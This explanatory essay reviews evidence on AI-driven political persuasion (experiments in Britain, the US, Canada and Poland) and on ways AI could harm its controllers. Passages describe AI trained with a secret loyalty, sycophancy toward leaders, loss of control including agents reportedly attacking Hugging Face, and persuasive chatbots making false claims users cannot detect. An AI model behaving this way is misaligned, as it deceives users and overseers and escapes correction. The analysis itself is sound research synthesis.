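# Could leaders use AI to manipulate populations, and could AI harm those who control it?

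## What the two concerns claim

Artificial intelligence (AI) raises two separate concerns about political power. The first is that leaders could use AI to shape what whole populations believe, including what they believe about AI itself. The second is that AI could harm the leaders who control it. "Leaders" means heads of state and their governments, political parties, and the owners and executives of the companies that build AI systems. Anyone who can train, configure or command an AI system controls it. Leaders differ considerably in their powers over AI. An owner can order engineers to retrain a system, while a government can buy systems, commission them or regulate the company that makes them. Parties mostly rent systems that are available to anyone.

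An example of the first concern comes from an interview by Frances (2026) in *Chatbot-Generated Propaganda Threatens Democracy*. The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre described how the Trump administration circulated a photograph of a woman being arrested by immigration officers, which someone had altered with AI so that she seemed to be crying. It was one of at least 14 AI-generated images the administration put out within a year. The White House commented that "the memes will continue". Pierre cited no measurement of the picture's effect on opinion, so the case shows that a government was willing to use AI this way, but not whether it worked.

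Chinese censorship is an example of the second concern. The political scientist Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes a study by Eddie Yang, then a doctoral student. Yang obtained a model that a Chinese social media company had built to score posts for political sensitivity, and tested it on posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform. Decades of censorship have taught Chinese users to watch their words, so their posts contain very little information about what angry people would write in a crisis, when the government would most need the model to work. Adding more posts of the same kind hardly helped. These were simulations, and no government fell, but the weakness came from the censorship itself rather than from sabotage.

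### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Persuasion means changing someone's view through communication, whether honest or dishonest. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment, often while hiding the source or purpose. Coercion means threatening consequences so severe that no reasonable person would refuse to comply, and it can work without changing the person's view.

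Coercion is fairly easy to recognise, but the line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives an example. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more often when they hear that 90% survive it than when they hear that 10% die. Both figures state the same fact, and the surgeon has to mention one of them first. It is unclear whether a surgeon who deliberately picks the one that gets the patient to agree is manipulating the patient, even without lying.

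If manipulation is hidden influence, as some philosophers hold, then framing a patient's odds to influence their choice is probably manipulation, because the patient does not notice what the wording does. If manipulation is a kind of trickery, the answer is less clear, because the patient ends up with a true belief about the odds. Defenders of such "nudges" point out that some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counters with the example of a man on a packed subway car who is bound to bump into somebody, and who deliberately knocks a rival for a job out of the door. He is still to blame for doing that, even though he could not have avoided bumping into someone.

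Political cases are also hard to classify. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle 2021) discusses the "Daisy" advertisement from the 1964 American presidential election, in which a small child counts flowers just before a nuclear explosion, while a voice hints that Barry Goldwater would start a war. People often cite the advertisement as a textbook case of manipulation, but it frightened viewers openly, and it is hard to find any deception in it. No definition of manipulation matches ordinary usage in every case. One based on deception and bypassed judgment leaves out some nagging and peer pressure that people would ordinarily call manipulative.

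The hard cases for AI will often resemble the surgeon's. Suppose a chatbot's owner wants a tax proposal to pass, so the chatbot gives users accurate facts about it, but only those that support it. Users cannot see how the facts were selected. This matters politically because, as Noggle notes, manipulation seems to undermine the consent on which a democratic government's legitimacy rests. An autocracy relies less on that consent, so it has less legitimacy to lose this way.

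### Language models and agents

Most current worry about AI persuasion focuses on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots. Developers train an LLM on a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. At sufficient scale, this training produces a system that can explain, argue, translate and write computer code, but does not yet behave the way its developer would like.

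Developers adjust a model towards a chosen behaviour in a later stage called post-training. They might reward answers that people rate as helpful, for instance, or answers that change people's minds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that improvements in capability increasingly come from this stage, according to heise online's news account, *AI Safety Report 2026*.

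A system prompt is a cruder way to control a chatbot than post-training. It is a set of standing instructions that an operator writes in ordinary language and that users usually do not see. Changing it takes minutes and no machine learning skill. Controllers shape a chatbot's answers mainly through post-training and the system prompt.

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on an LLM, that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a computer terminal. A chatbot's bad answer does no harm until someone believes it or acts on it, but an agent may mistakenly send money or delete files before anyone reads what it wrote.

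### The first concern as a chain

The idea that a few people steer everyone else's opinions is much older than computers. In *Propaganda*, the American publicist Bernays (1928) wrote approvingly that those who manipulate public opinion form "an invisible government which is the true ruling power of our country". He argued that nobody has time to study every public question or test every brand of soap, so people let others narrow the choices for them. He called the organised effort to do this narrowing propaganda. He classed four of the eight important stories on one day's *New York Times* front page as propaganda, including a State Department report on China. He did not think the stories were false, but somebody had arranged each event so that the public would draw a conclusion. The title of his later essay, *The Engineering of Consent* (1947), is still in use as a phrase.

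The modern concern gives Bernays's invisible governors a machine that can talk to everyone at once. For that to amount to control over a population, five things have to be true:

1. AI changes people's views.
2. It reaches enough people to matter across a country.
3. Leaders control the message it delivers.
4. Leaders gain by using it, compared with the means they already have.
5. Rivals and the public do not cancel the effect.

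Persuasion experiments test the first link, which is the easiest to study. The other links depend on markets, laws, habits and the behaviour of opponents, and evidence for one link is little evidence for the next. An LLM might win arguments in a laboratory but have no audience among people who prefer entertainment. Even if it had a large audience, its owner might make more money by staying out of politics.

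Bernays gives two reasons for doubt. He described propaganda as an open competition among thousands of groups to influence the public. If they all have the same machine, their efforts may largely offset each other (the fifth link). He also thought that an audience could control its supposed masters. Once a group has settled on a picture of the world, he wrote, it can turn the leaders of opinion into "mere bits of driftwood in the surf". His example was the Ku Klux Klan, whose leader offered a picture that fit his followers' existing prejudices. On that account, the propagandist succeeds by guessing where people already want to go, and his influence falls well short of control.

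The chain also holds only if every link does, so it is usually less likely to hold than any single link. If each of the five links had an 80% chance of holding, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about 33% of the time. These numbers are only an illustration, and real links can hold partially. For example, a leader who shifts 2% of voters has not engineered a nation's consent, but that shift may be enough to win a close election.

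### The second concern as four routes

The second concern is that AI could harm its controllers in any of four ways: by giving them false information, making them dependent, serving someone else, or acting on its own. If these were independent and each had a 20% chance of leading to harm, there would be a 59% chance that at least one did. A sceptic therefore has to rebut all four, whereas rebutting the first concern takes only one failed step in its argument.

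**False information.** Rulers had this problem long before AI. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, observed that a dictator cannot know whether his people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent him every available prize for it, and he concluded that only the Greeks really knew how to listen. The dilemma is that the more a ruler represses dissent, the less he learns about what people think, because they are afraid to speak.

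In *Sparks and prairie fires*, the economist Kuran (1989) looked at the same silence from the subjects' side. People often state views in public that they don't hold in private, usually out of fear or social pressure. Kuran calls this preference falsification, and it makes a government look unshakeable. If a minor event then makes the opposition seem slightly larger, a few more people dare to speak, and support for the government can collapse. Kuran later told the online magazine *Persuasion* that weeks before the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin told an audience he would not live to see the great revolution.

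How much this should worry a ruler is open to dispute. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, put the problem into a formal model. Let *p* be the probability, before any evidence comes in, that the ruler is popular. Let *q* be the probability that an unhappy public will display support anyway, which rises with repression. A popular ruler always gets the display. After seeing a cheering crowd, the ruler should then put the probability that he really is popular at

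*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*).

If a ruler has *p* = 0.3, the cheering raises his estimate to 81% in a mild regime, where *q* is 0.1. In a harsh regime, where *q* is 0.9, his estimate rises only to 32%, so he learns almost nothing from the cheering.

But repression has a second effect in the model: it makes it easier for the ruler to call out the security forces. A very repressive ruler therefore calls them out whatever the crowd does, and survives. The mildest regimes face no dilemma, because the cheering is probably sincere and the opposition knows it. The danger comes at intermediate levels of repression, when the ruler was unlikely to be popular to start with. He may then gamble that the cheers are real while his opponents gamble that they are not. Gehlbach and colleagues give the example of Nicolae Ceaușescu, the Romanian dictator, who walked onto a balcony in Bucharest in late 1989 expecting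 applause, met jeers, and was dead within four days. So Wintrobe's dilemma is real, but it does not follow that more repression always makes a ruler less safe. Managed elections can also ease the dilemma.

An AI system that reads millions of public posts has a far larger sample of the cheering, but that does not lower *q*. Yang had roughly this problem with his censorship model. Surveillance systems can also wrongly flag innocent people, and a chatbot may tell a leader what he wants to hear, which researchers call sycophancy.

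**Dependence.** A leader might receive good advice from an AI system for years and lose the ability to manage without it. Wiener (1960), a mathematician, described an early form of this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. He pointed out that automation takes away the operator's understanding of how the machine reaches its conclusions. The operator can still criticise the machine in theory, but his criticism may come long after it could do any good. Wiener compared the operator to a Roman slaveholder with a clever Greek philosopher for a slave, and supposed that the slave must often have ended up directing the master.

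Few heads of state build their own AI, so most rely on a company and its engineers. The company, an engineer or someone who has broken into its computers might train the AI to have a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the apparent controller. The AI could work perfectly well for the leader until the leader and that other person wanted different things. The leader would then be mistaken about who controls the AI, even though the AI had not rebelled against human control.

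**An AI that acts on its own.** This concern, too, is usually traced to Wiener. His central example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. It makes so many bottles that he goes bankrupt with unsold stock before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The factory followed his instructions, but they didn't capture what he wanted. Wiener also imagined a machine that learns strategy from war games and wins on points, but the nation does not survive. He warned that people who use machines too fast to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they put in is the one they really have.

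In the bottle factory example, the AI followed its instructions. A more serious version of the concern is loss of control, in which the people responsible for an AI system can no longer direct, correct or stop it. AI agents have made this less hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI found that a swarm of its agents had likely attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### How the two concerns pull against each other

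The concern that leaders could use AI to manipulate populations assumes that they can direct it reliably, while the concern that AI could harm those leaders assumes that they cannot. Someone who fully accepts both concerns needs to explain how both assumptions could be true.

Farrell's essay takes one side in a dispute over this point. In 2018 the historian Yuval Harari argued that AI would suit authoritarian rule because governments could gather vast amounts of data, work out what people want and manipulate those desires, which would turn centralised power from a handicap into an advantage. Farrell and two colleagues replied that such regimes have bad data because officials' careers depend on the numbers, and that machine learning does not remove this political problem. Farrell acknowledges that they were arguing only that this was plausible, and Yang's later study supports only part of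 their reply. Poor data would undermine Harari's feedback loop, in which the system learns from people how to manipulate them, but it would not stop a government from broadcasting a message that needs no feedback.

Wiener summarized the conflict: "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." If he was right, the AI clever enough to sway a nation is also the least likely to take orders. But his support for this is an analogy with slavery, and the claim depends heavily on the word "complete." People employ lawyers who know far more law than they do, for example, and those lawyers mostly do what they were hired to do.

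Both concerns can hold at once in several ways. The simplest is that an AI system could be more than reliable enough for propaganda but far too unreliable to inform a leader's decisions. A propaganda campaign can survive one wrong message in twenty, but a president may not survive acting on one wrong report about his army's loyalty.

The leaders who use AI to manipulate people may also be different from the leaders it harms. If a company's owner quietly adjusts a chatbot that both the voters and the prime minister consult, the owner is manipulating the population, as in the first concern, and the prime minister is one of the leaders harmed, as in the second. Or the two may happen in sequence. Leaders might direct one AI system quite well, then hand more of the work to a later, more capable one and lose control of it.

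The last possibility follows from Kuran's work. Suppose a leader runs a large AI persuasion campaign, and afterwards the public says what he hoped to hear. If people have really changed their minds, his dilemma has eased, because they now say in public what they think. If they have only learned which opinions are safe to express, he has raised *q* and knows less than before. He would hear the same public statements in both cases, and an AI system that learned from those statements would also have trouble telling the cases apart.

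## How far conversation with AI changes political views

Researchers can test whether AI changes people's views, the first link in the chain, with a fairly simple experiment. They ask people where they stand on a question, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, have them chat with an AI system instructed to argue for one side, and then ask again. They assign the conversations at random, so a difference between the groups afterwards comes from the conversations or from luck, and with thousands of participants luck plays a small part.

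*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, which ran in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. In it, 76,977 adults talked with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two exchanges or continue for up to ten, and they averaged seven over nine minutes. Across all the models and methods, people ended up about 9.4 points closer to the position the AI argued for than a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

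The measured effects were smaller in experiments on elections. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied the 2024 presidential election in the United States (2,306 people) and the 2025 elections in Canada (1,530) and Poland (2,118). Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates, then marked a preference between them on a 0–100 scale. These experiments had no group without a persuasive chatbot, so the main result is the gap in preference between people whose chatbots argued for opposite candidates. It was 2.9 points in the United States, 10.0 in Canada and 9.9 in Poland.

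Press accounts of this work often give a shift of about 10 points for Canada and Poland. That figure is correct as the gap between two groups that chatbots moved in opposite directions, but each group moved only about five points from where it started. Bailey and Torres (2025) reported in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that, in the United States, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. That figure covers only people who began on the other side, whose preferences moved most. Across the whole American sample, the gap was 2.9 points, or roughly 1.5 points in each direction if the two chatbots were equally persuasive.

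Americans had probably made up their minds already. Together, people's starting preference and the chatbot they were assigned explain 94% of the variation in final answers in the American data, against 79% in Canada and Poland. The American experiment was also set up differently, so this may not be the whole explanation. But it fits well with a fourth experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which about 500 people discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. A pro-legalisation chatbot moved strong opponents 15 points further than a control conversation did. Among people in the middle of the scale, those who talked to the "yes" chatbot ended up 23 points apart from those who talked to the "no" chatbot. The same conversations had no detectable effect on views about legalising cannabis, which most participants had presumably thought about before.

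### What a shift of four points means

A four-point shift would move one person's answer from, say, 46 to 50 on a slider. Her answers may vary that much from one ordinary day to another.

A group average doesn't show how the movement is distributed. An average of four points could mean that everyone moved four points, that one person in ten moved 40 points and nobody else moved, or that one in 25 crossed the entire scale. The difference matters in an election. If every voter in a polarised country moves four points, hardly anyone crosses the middle, because most people started near one end, but if one in 25 crosses the entire scale, 4% of voters have changed sides.

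The American vote intentions suggest that a minority of people moved a long way, rather than everyone moving by the same small amount. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked with the pro-Trump one, while the gap in average preference was 2.9 points. If everyone had moved by the same small amount, it would be surprising for about three voters in a hundred to give a different answer. Some of these people may previously have been non-voters, because each chatbot also made its candidate's supporters say they were about two points more likely to vote.

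### AI against debate champions and canvassers

The significance of a nine-point shift on a policy question depends on how much a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with expert humans on ten British policy questions, in experiments that ran from October 2025 to May 2026. The AI systems included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The people being persuaded were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI.

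The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives each group's effect compared with the control group, in points on the 0–100 scale, and the AI's lead over that group.

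| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, the debaters spent another eight hours using a tool that showed how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and what the AI would have written at any stage. They then wrote longer messages with more facts, but they improved by one point, which could have been chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI's average.

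The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while an AI system produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached champion debaters disappeared. The experiment also slowed the humans down somewhat by barring them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign's staff could do both, but they could not write 294 words in a second, and the campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

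These were also text conversations between strangers. Canvassers normally work face to face, and a friend's message may be more persuasive than a stranger's. The comparison therefore applies much better to text campaigns and online arguments than to door-to-door canvassing or conversations with friends and family.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a further test, run in November 2025, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 on 6,157 people. The test included no human persuaders because an earlier generation of models had already outperformed them in a first round. Grok 4 had the smallest effect, but it was still about four times its standard error, which chance would rarely produce.

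### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

A chatbot's persuasiveness might depend on how large the model is, how its developer adjusted it, what instructions it is given or how much it knows about the listener. The British experiments of 2025 varied all four.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a tenfold increase in training computation adding about 1.6 points. Size made no reliable difference among the commercial models, which their developers had adjusted in different and undisclosed ways. The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people's views by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or Grok 3, which were probably much larger.

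Post-training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, of about the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation. OpenAI had not announced either version as a persuasion tool. The researchers also tried to make models more persuasive on purpose, in two ways:

- They trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This made no detectable difference to persuasion.
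- They trained a second model, on 56,283 conversations, to predict how far each possible reply would move the listener. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points for open models, which anyone can download and modify.

With the second method, a model small enough to run on a laptop went from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, around 0.6 points, possibly because their draft replies were too similar for the choice between them to matter.

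Changing the prompt was the easiest way to make a chatbot more persuasive. The researchers randomly gave each chatbot one of eight strategies. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies that political psychologists favour did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (using sympathetic listening and personal stories).

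Personalising messages added surprisingly little to AI's persuasiveness, though many people's worst fear about AI persuasion is a machine that learns each person's weak spots. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, described a possible "manipulation machine" that would infer people's personalities from text and write political advertisements to match. The British experiments gave chatbots people's starting opinions and their reasons, and in some versions also their age, party, ideology and other details. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. In Poland, Lin and colleagues found that removing the personal information did not significantly reduce persuasion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages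 were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

This evidence is fairly strong against the simple version of the fear, but even the "impersonal" chatbots adapted to each person to some extent, because they responded to whatever that person had just written. The experiments also didn't test the kind of profile a company could build from years of someone's private chats, which would contain much more than a dozen facts from a survey form.

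Argyle and colleagues also found no clear benefit from interaction itself. But in the British study, talking with GPT-4o moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. The British sample was very large and the difference was clear, so interactive AI probably persuades better than a short text. Part of the advantage may come from length, since seven exchanges have room for many more arguments than 200 words.

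### Why many claims persuade

The number of factual claims may also explain much of the remaining difference in persuasion. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. The estimated correlation is 0.76, but it is very uncertain, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.99. It also doesn't prove that the claims caused the extra persuasion, because a strategy that produces more claims changes other things too.

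Lin and colleagues have better evidence because they told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence in some conversations. With that instruction, the gap between the two sides fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Similarly, slowing down the AI in the 2026 experiments cut the number of claims from about 37 per conversation to 12 and reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points.

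There are at least three possible explanations for this. Each claim might add a little weight to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. Or people might not weigh the claims at all, and simply take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data from Hackenburg and colleagues can't distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters because the first two look like ordinary reasoning, while the third looks more like a way of bypassing it.

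### The cost in accuracy

The more persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system with web search to check 466,769 claims from their 2025 experiments, after confirming that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Overall, 81% of the claims were mostly accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use information. For GPT-4.5, it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

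The researchers also estimated the effects of combining the best model, prompt, post-training and personal information. Such a chatbot would move people 15.9 points on average, and 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, about 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The evidence suggests that lies don't persuade better than the truth. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A specialist asked by Science Media Centre Spain about the British experiments and those of Lin and colleagues pointed out that neither paper says inaccurate information is more persuasive. Models may make false claims because they run short of true ones when they have to produce 25 facts in nine minutes.

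Unfortunately, people in the 2026 experiments hardly noticed false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from accurate ones. Lying therefore neither helps nor hurts a persuader much, and the audience's reaction gives him no reason to check his facts. The accuracy of a persuasive chatbot then depends on whoever builds and instructs it.

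One side's chatbots may also make more errors than the other's. In the American election experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot was considerably less accurate than the pro-Harris one, and Lin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they had 12 other models write opening messages. Vargiu and Nai (2025) highlighted this problem with right-wing positions in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, and Nature Asia (2025) quotes them as saying that persuasion can exploit "imbalances in what the models 'know'".

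The difference between the two chatbots is probably real, but its exact size is hard to trust. The AI fact-checker's score mixes false statements with opinions. It gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Harris's openness and to one praising Trump's integrity, partly for being subjective and one-sided. Lin and colleagues defended the score by showing 80 of the fact-checker's verdicts to a politically balanced group of about 800 people, who on average agreed with every verdict. But the agreement was mild (4.4 on a scale of 1 to 6), and people who have just read a verdict may tend to go along with it.

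### How much of the effect lasts

Hackenburg and colleagues contacted British participants again a month later and found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o on their political views remained.

The commonly quoted American figure, that about a third of the effect remains after a month, is weaker than it sounds because it compares each person's change at the follow-up with the same person's change right after the conversation. It counts anyone whose opinion changed and stayed changed, including people who talked themselves into a new view while filling in the questionnaire. A more direct test compares people assigned to the pro-Harris chatbot with those assigned to the pro-Trump one. By that measure, about 26% of the original gap in candidate preference remained, or roughly three-quarters of a point, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Lin and colleagues reply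 that the direct test often misses real effects, and their simulations support this. That is a good reason not to conclude that the effect vanished, but it doesn't show that a third of it remained.

The longest follow-up found that most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to people who had talked with an AI or a human persuader five to ten months earlier, and 2,782 of them answered the same policy questions again. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (plausible range 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero.

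Roughly 40% of the change in opinion remained after one month in one set of experiments, and 14% remained after five to ten months in another. If opinions had kept fading at the rate of the first month, nothing measurable would have been left by then. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differed, but it suggests that most of the change fades quickly and a small part lasts. If so, a single conversation would have little effect in a campaign unless it took place shortly before the vote. Nobody has yet measured whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which matters more for people who use a chatbot every day.

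### How far the results apply outside the experiments

The most common objection is that the participants were paid volunteers. They had signed up for surveys, knew they were taking part in research and had an incentive to read what appeared on the screen. The British participants did stay much longer than the two exchanges their payment required, so the conversations held their attention once they started. But this is little evidence of whether people would start a conversation with a political chatbot on their own, which affects how many people an AI reaches rather than how persuasive it is.

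Participants might also have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Part of the effect lasted for months, which suggests that this was not the main cause. It could still have inflated the effect measured right after the session.

People may also not act on the opinions they state. Lin and colleagues asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day, but stating an intention takes less effort than voting. The best evidence on behaviour comes from charitable donations. In the last of the 2026 experiments, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. They increased donations by about 7 pence per person compared with the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased them by about 21 pence. Most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since it raised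 the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did. About four and a half months later, when people received another £1 and the same choice, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect.

This shows that a chatbot can get people to donate real money, but the sum was tiny and few people oppose the cause, so politics may work differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), by several of the same researchers, describes chatbots that got people to sign petitions and donate. It also found that the fact-heavy style that works best on opinions was less effective at getting people to act, and that a chatbot's effect on opinions could be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. A shift of several points on an opinion slider is therefore a poor predictor of a shift in votes.

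Some critics also say that chatbots mainly move people on topics they care little about, and some evidence supports this. Shifts were largest on the psychedelics measure and smallest on the American presidential election, and in Britain the AI's lead over humans was greater among people who knew less about the issue. But the lead was still 5.4 points among the better informed, and it held on all ten policies. Governments also decide many questions that few voters have thought about, so influence over weakly held opinions could still be valuable.

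The last objection is that none of this is manipulation. Most of the claims were true, and removing the facts cut the effect by at least half. Most of us would welcome people changing their minds because they had learned something. But a large minority of the claims were false, listeners could not tell which, and the chatbots chose their facts to suit one side.

In some cases the researchers also hid the AI's purpose. According to the supplement to the paper by Lin and colleagues, the American participants were told beforehand that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and learned its real instructions only afterwards. Nature Asia, however, states that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. If manipulation is defined by hidden purpose, telling participants that the AI was neutral was manipulation, however accurate its facts were. The secrecy may also have made the AI more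 persuasive. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that chatbots persuade less when people think they are politically biased, so a party or an owner with a known agenda would have a reason to hide it.

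## From experiments to whole populations

Participants in a persuasion experiment have already agreed to talk to the chatbot, but a leader trying to sway a whole country has to reach people who haven't. The attempt works only if those people pay attention and keep their new view until they act on it, even after hearing from the other side.

An invented example shows how quickly these steps shrink an effect. Suppose a country has a million voters, and 5% of them talk to a persuasive chatbot run by one party. Of those, 4% switch to the party, and a third of the switchers stay with it. In the right-hand column, the persuasion comes instead from everyday AI assistants, which reach half of all voters. The other assumptions stay the same.

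| Illustrative example | Party chatbot | Everyday assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Voters reached | 50,000 (5%) | 500,000 (50%) |
| Voters who switch at first | 2,000 (0.2%) | 20,000 (2%) |
| Voters who stay switched | about 670 (0.07%) | about 6,700 (0.7%) |
| Lasting change in the gap between two parties | 0.13 points | 1.3 points |

The last row is double the one above it because each voter who switches takes a vote from one party and gives it to the other. The party chatbot would change the result only if the election was almost tied, while the assistants could change the result of a fairly close one.

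Halving any one of these assumptions halves the result, so the ones with the widest range of realistic values matter most. Follow-up results for the share of the effect that lasts differed only by a factor of about three. The switching rate is less certain, and one in 25 is a high estimate for an American presidential election, where chatbots arguing for opposing sides left voting intentions only about three points apart. Reach could be anything from under 1% of voters to half of them. The example also leaves out opponents, who could cancel the whole effect.

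### Getting people to talk to a chatbot

Most persuasion experiments do not measure reach, but Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it, and tested both.

For the second step, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet argue that illegal immigrants should qualify for the cheaper tuition that state colleges offer residents. Support rose by about 13 percentage points immediately and was still about five points higher a month later. A three-minute video of a teacher making the same case did equally well. In a second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds did about as well as a newer model. Today's models would probably beat the advertisements, given how they did against debaters and canvassers in 2026. But even a more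 persuasive chatbot can only persuade people who talk to it.

For the first step, the researchers advertised their chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to chat with it. The advertisement reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one per hundred users reached. If every voter in the example saw such an advertisement, the lasting effect would be about 0.01% of votes instead of 0.07%.

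Chen and colleagues estimated that a chatbot costs between $48 and $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for video advertising. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect would survive outside a survey, where nobody tells viewers to pay attention. The researchers put this question to 12 experts, whose median answer was 14% and lowest was 1%. To be conservative, the researchers used 1% for the video, but they left the chatbot's effect at 100%. With the experts' median, video would cost about $7 per persuaded voter.

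Some difference in treatment is reasonable, because a person who types replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention. But the researchers acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since the paid survey-takers engaged more willingly than the people who came through Meta. Their cheapest conversations are also hard to scale up, because the participants came from a survey platform with about 110,000 American users. Talking to all of them would win about 5,500 votes.

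Everyday assistants avoid the recruitment problem because people already come to them with questions. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary.

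Reaching half the electorate is therefore plausible if any contact counts. But a search summary is a few sentences long, far shorter than the conversations in the experiments. Only 1% of those surveyed considered AI their most credible source of election information. The right-hand column of the example assumes long political conversations with half the country, all pushing voters the same way, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

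### How people judge AI outreach

People might also refuse to deal with a campaign's chatbot, or resent the campaign for using one. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Each participant named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the opposing side that wanted to talk about it. In these descriptions, the campaign would send either a human or a chatbot, and it wanted either to inform people or to persuade them.

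On seven-point scales, people rated the chatbot outreach almost 0.6 points less acceptable than the human outreach in both countries. They also rated the organisations behind the chatbot outreach about half a point worse, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. An openly persuasive aim separately worsened reactions, and its largest effect was on whether people felt the outreach threatened their freedom to think for themselves.

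However, people were not measurably more or less willing to take part with a chatbot than with a human. Willingness was low in both cases, averaging 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain, below the scale's midpoint of four. In Britain, people who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to the chatbot, which suggests that AI might reach some people who would never talk to a human canvasser.

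So the study gives little reason to lower the reach figure because of hostility to AI. The harm is to the campaign's reputation, which a campaign that counted only conversations would miss. However, participants were reacting to a written description of an opponent's campaign, and none of them had to decide whether to answer a real message. People may judge a chatbot from their own side less harshly.

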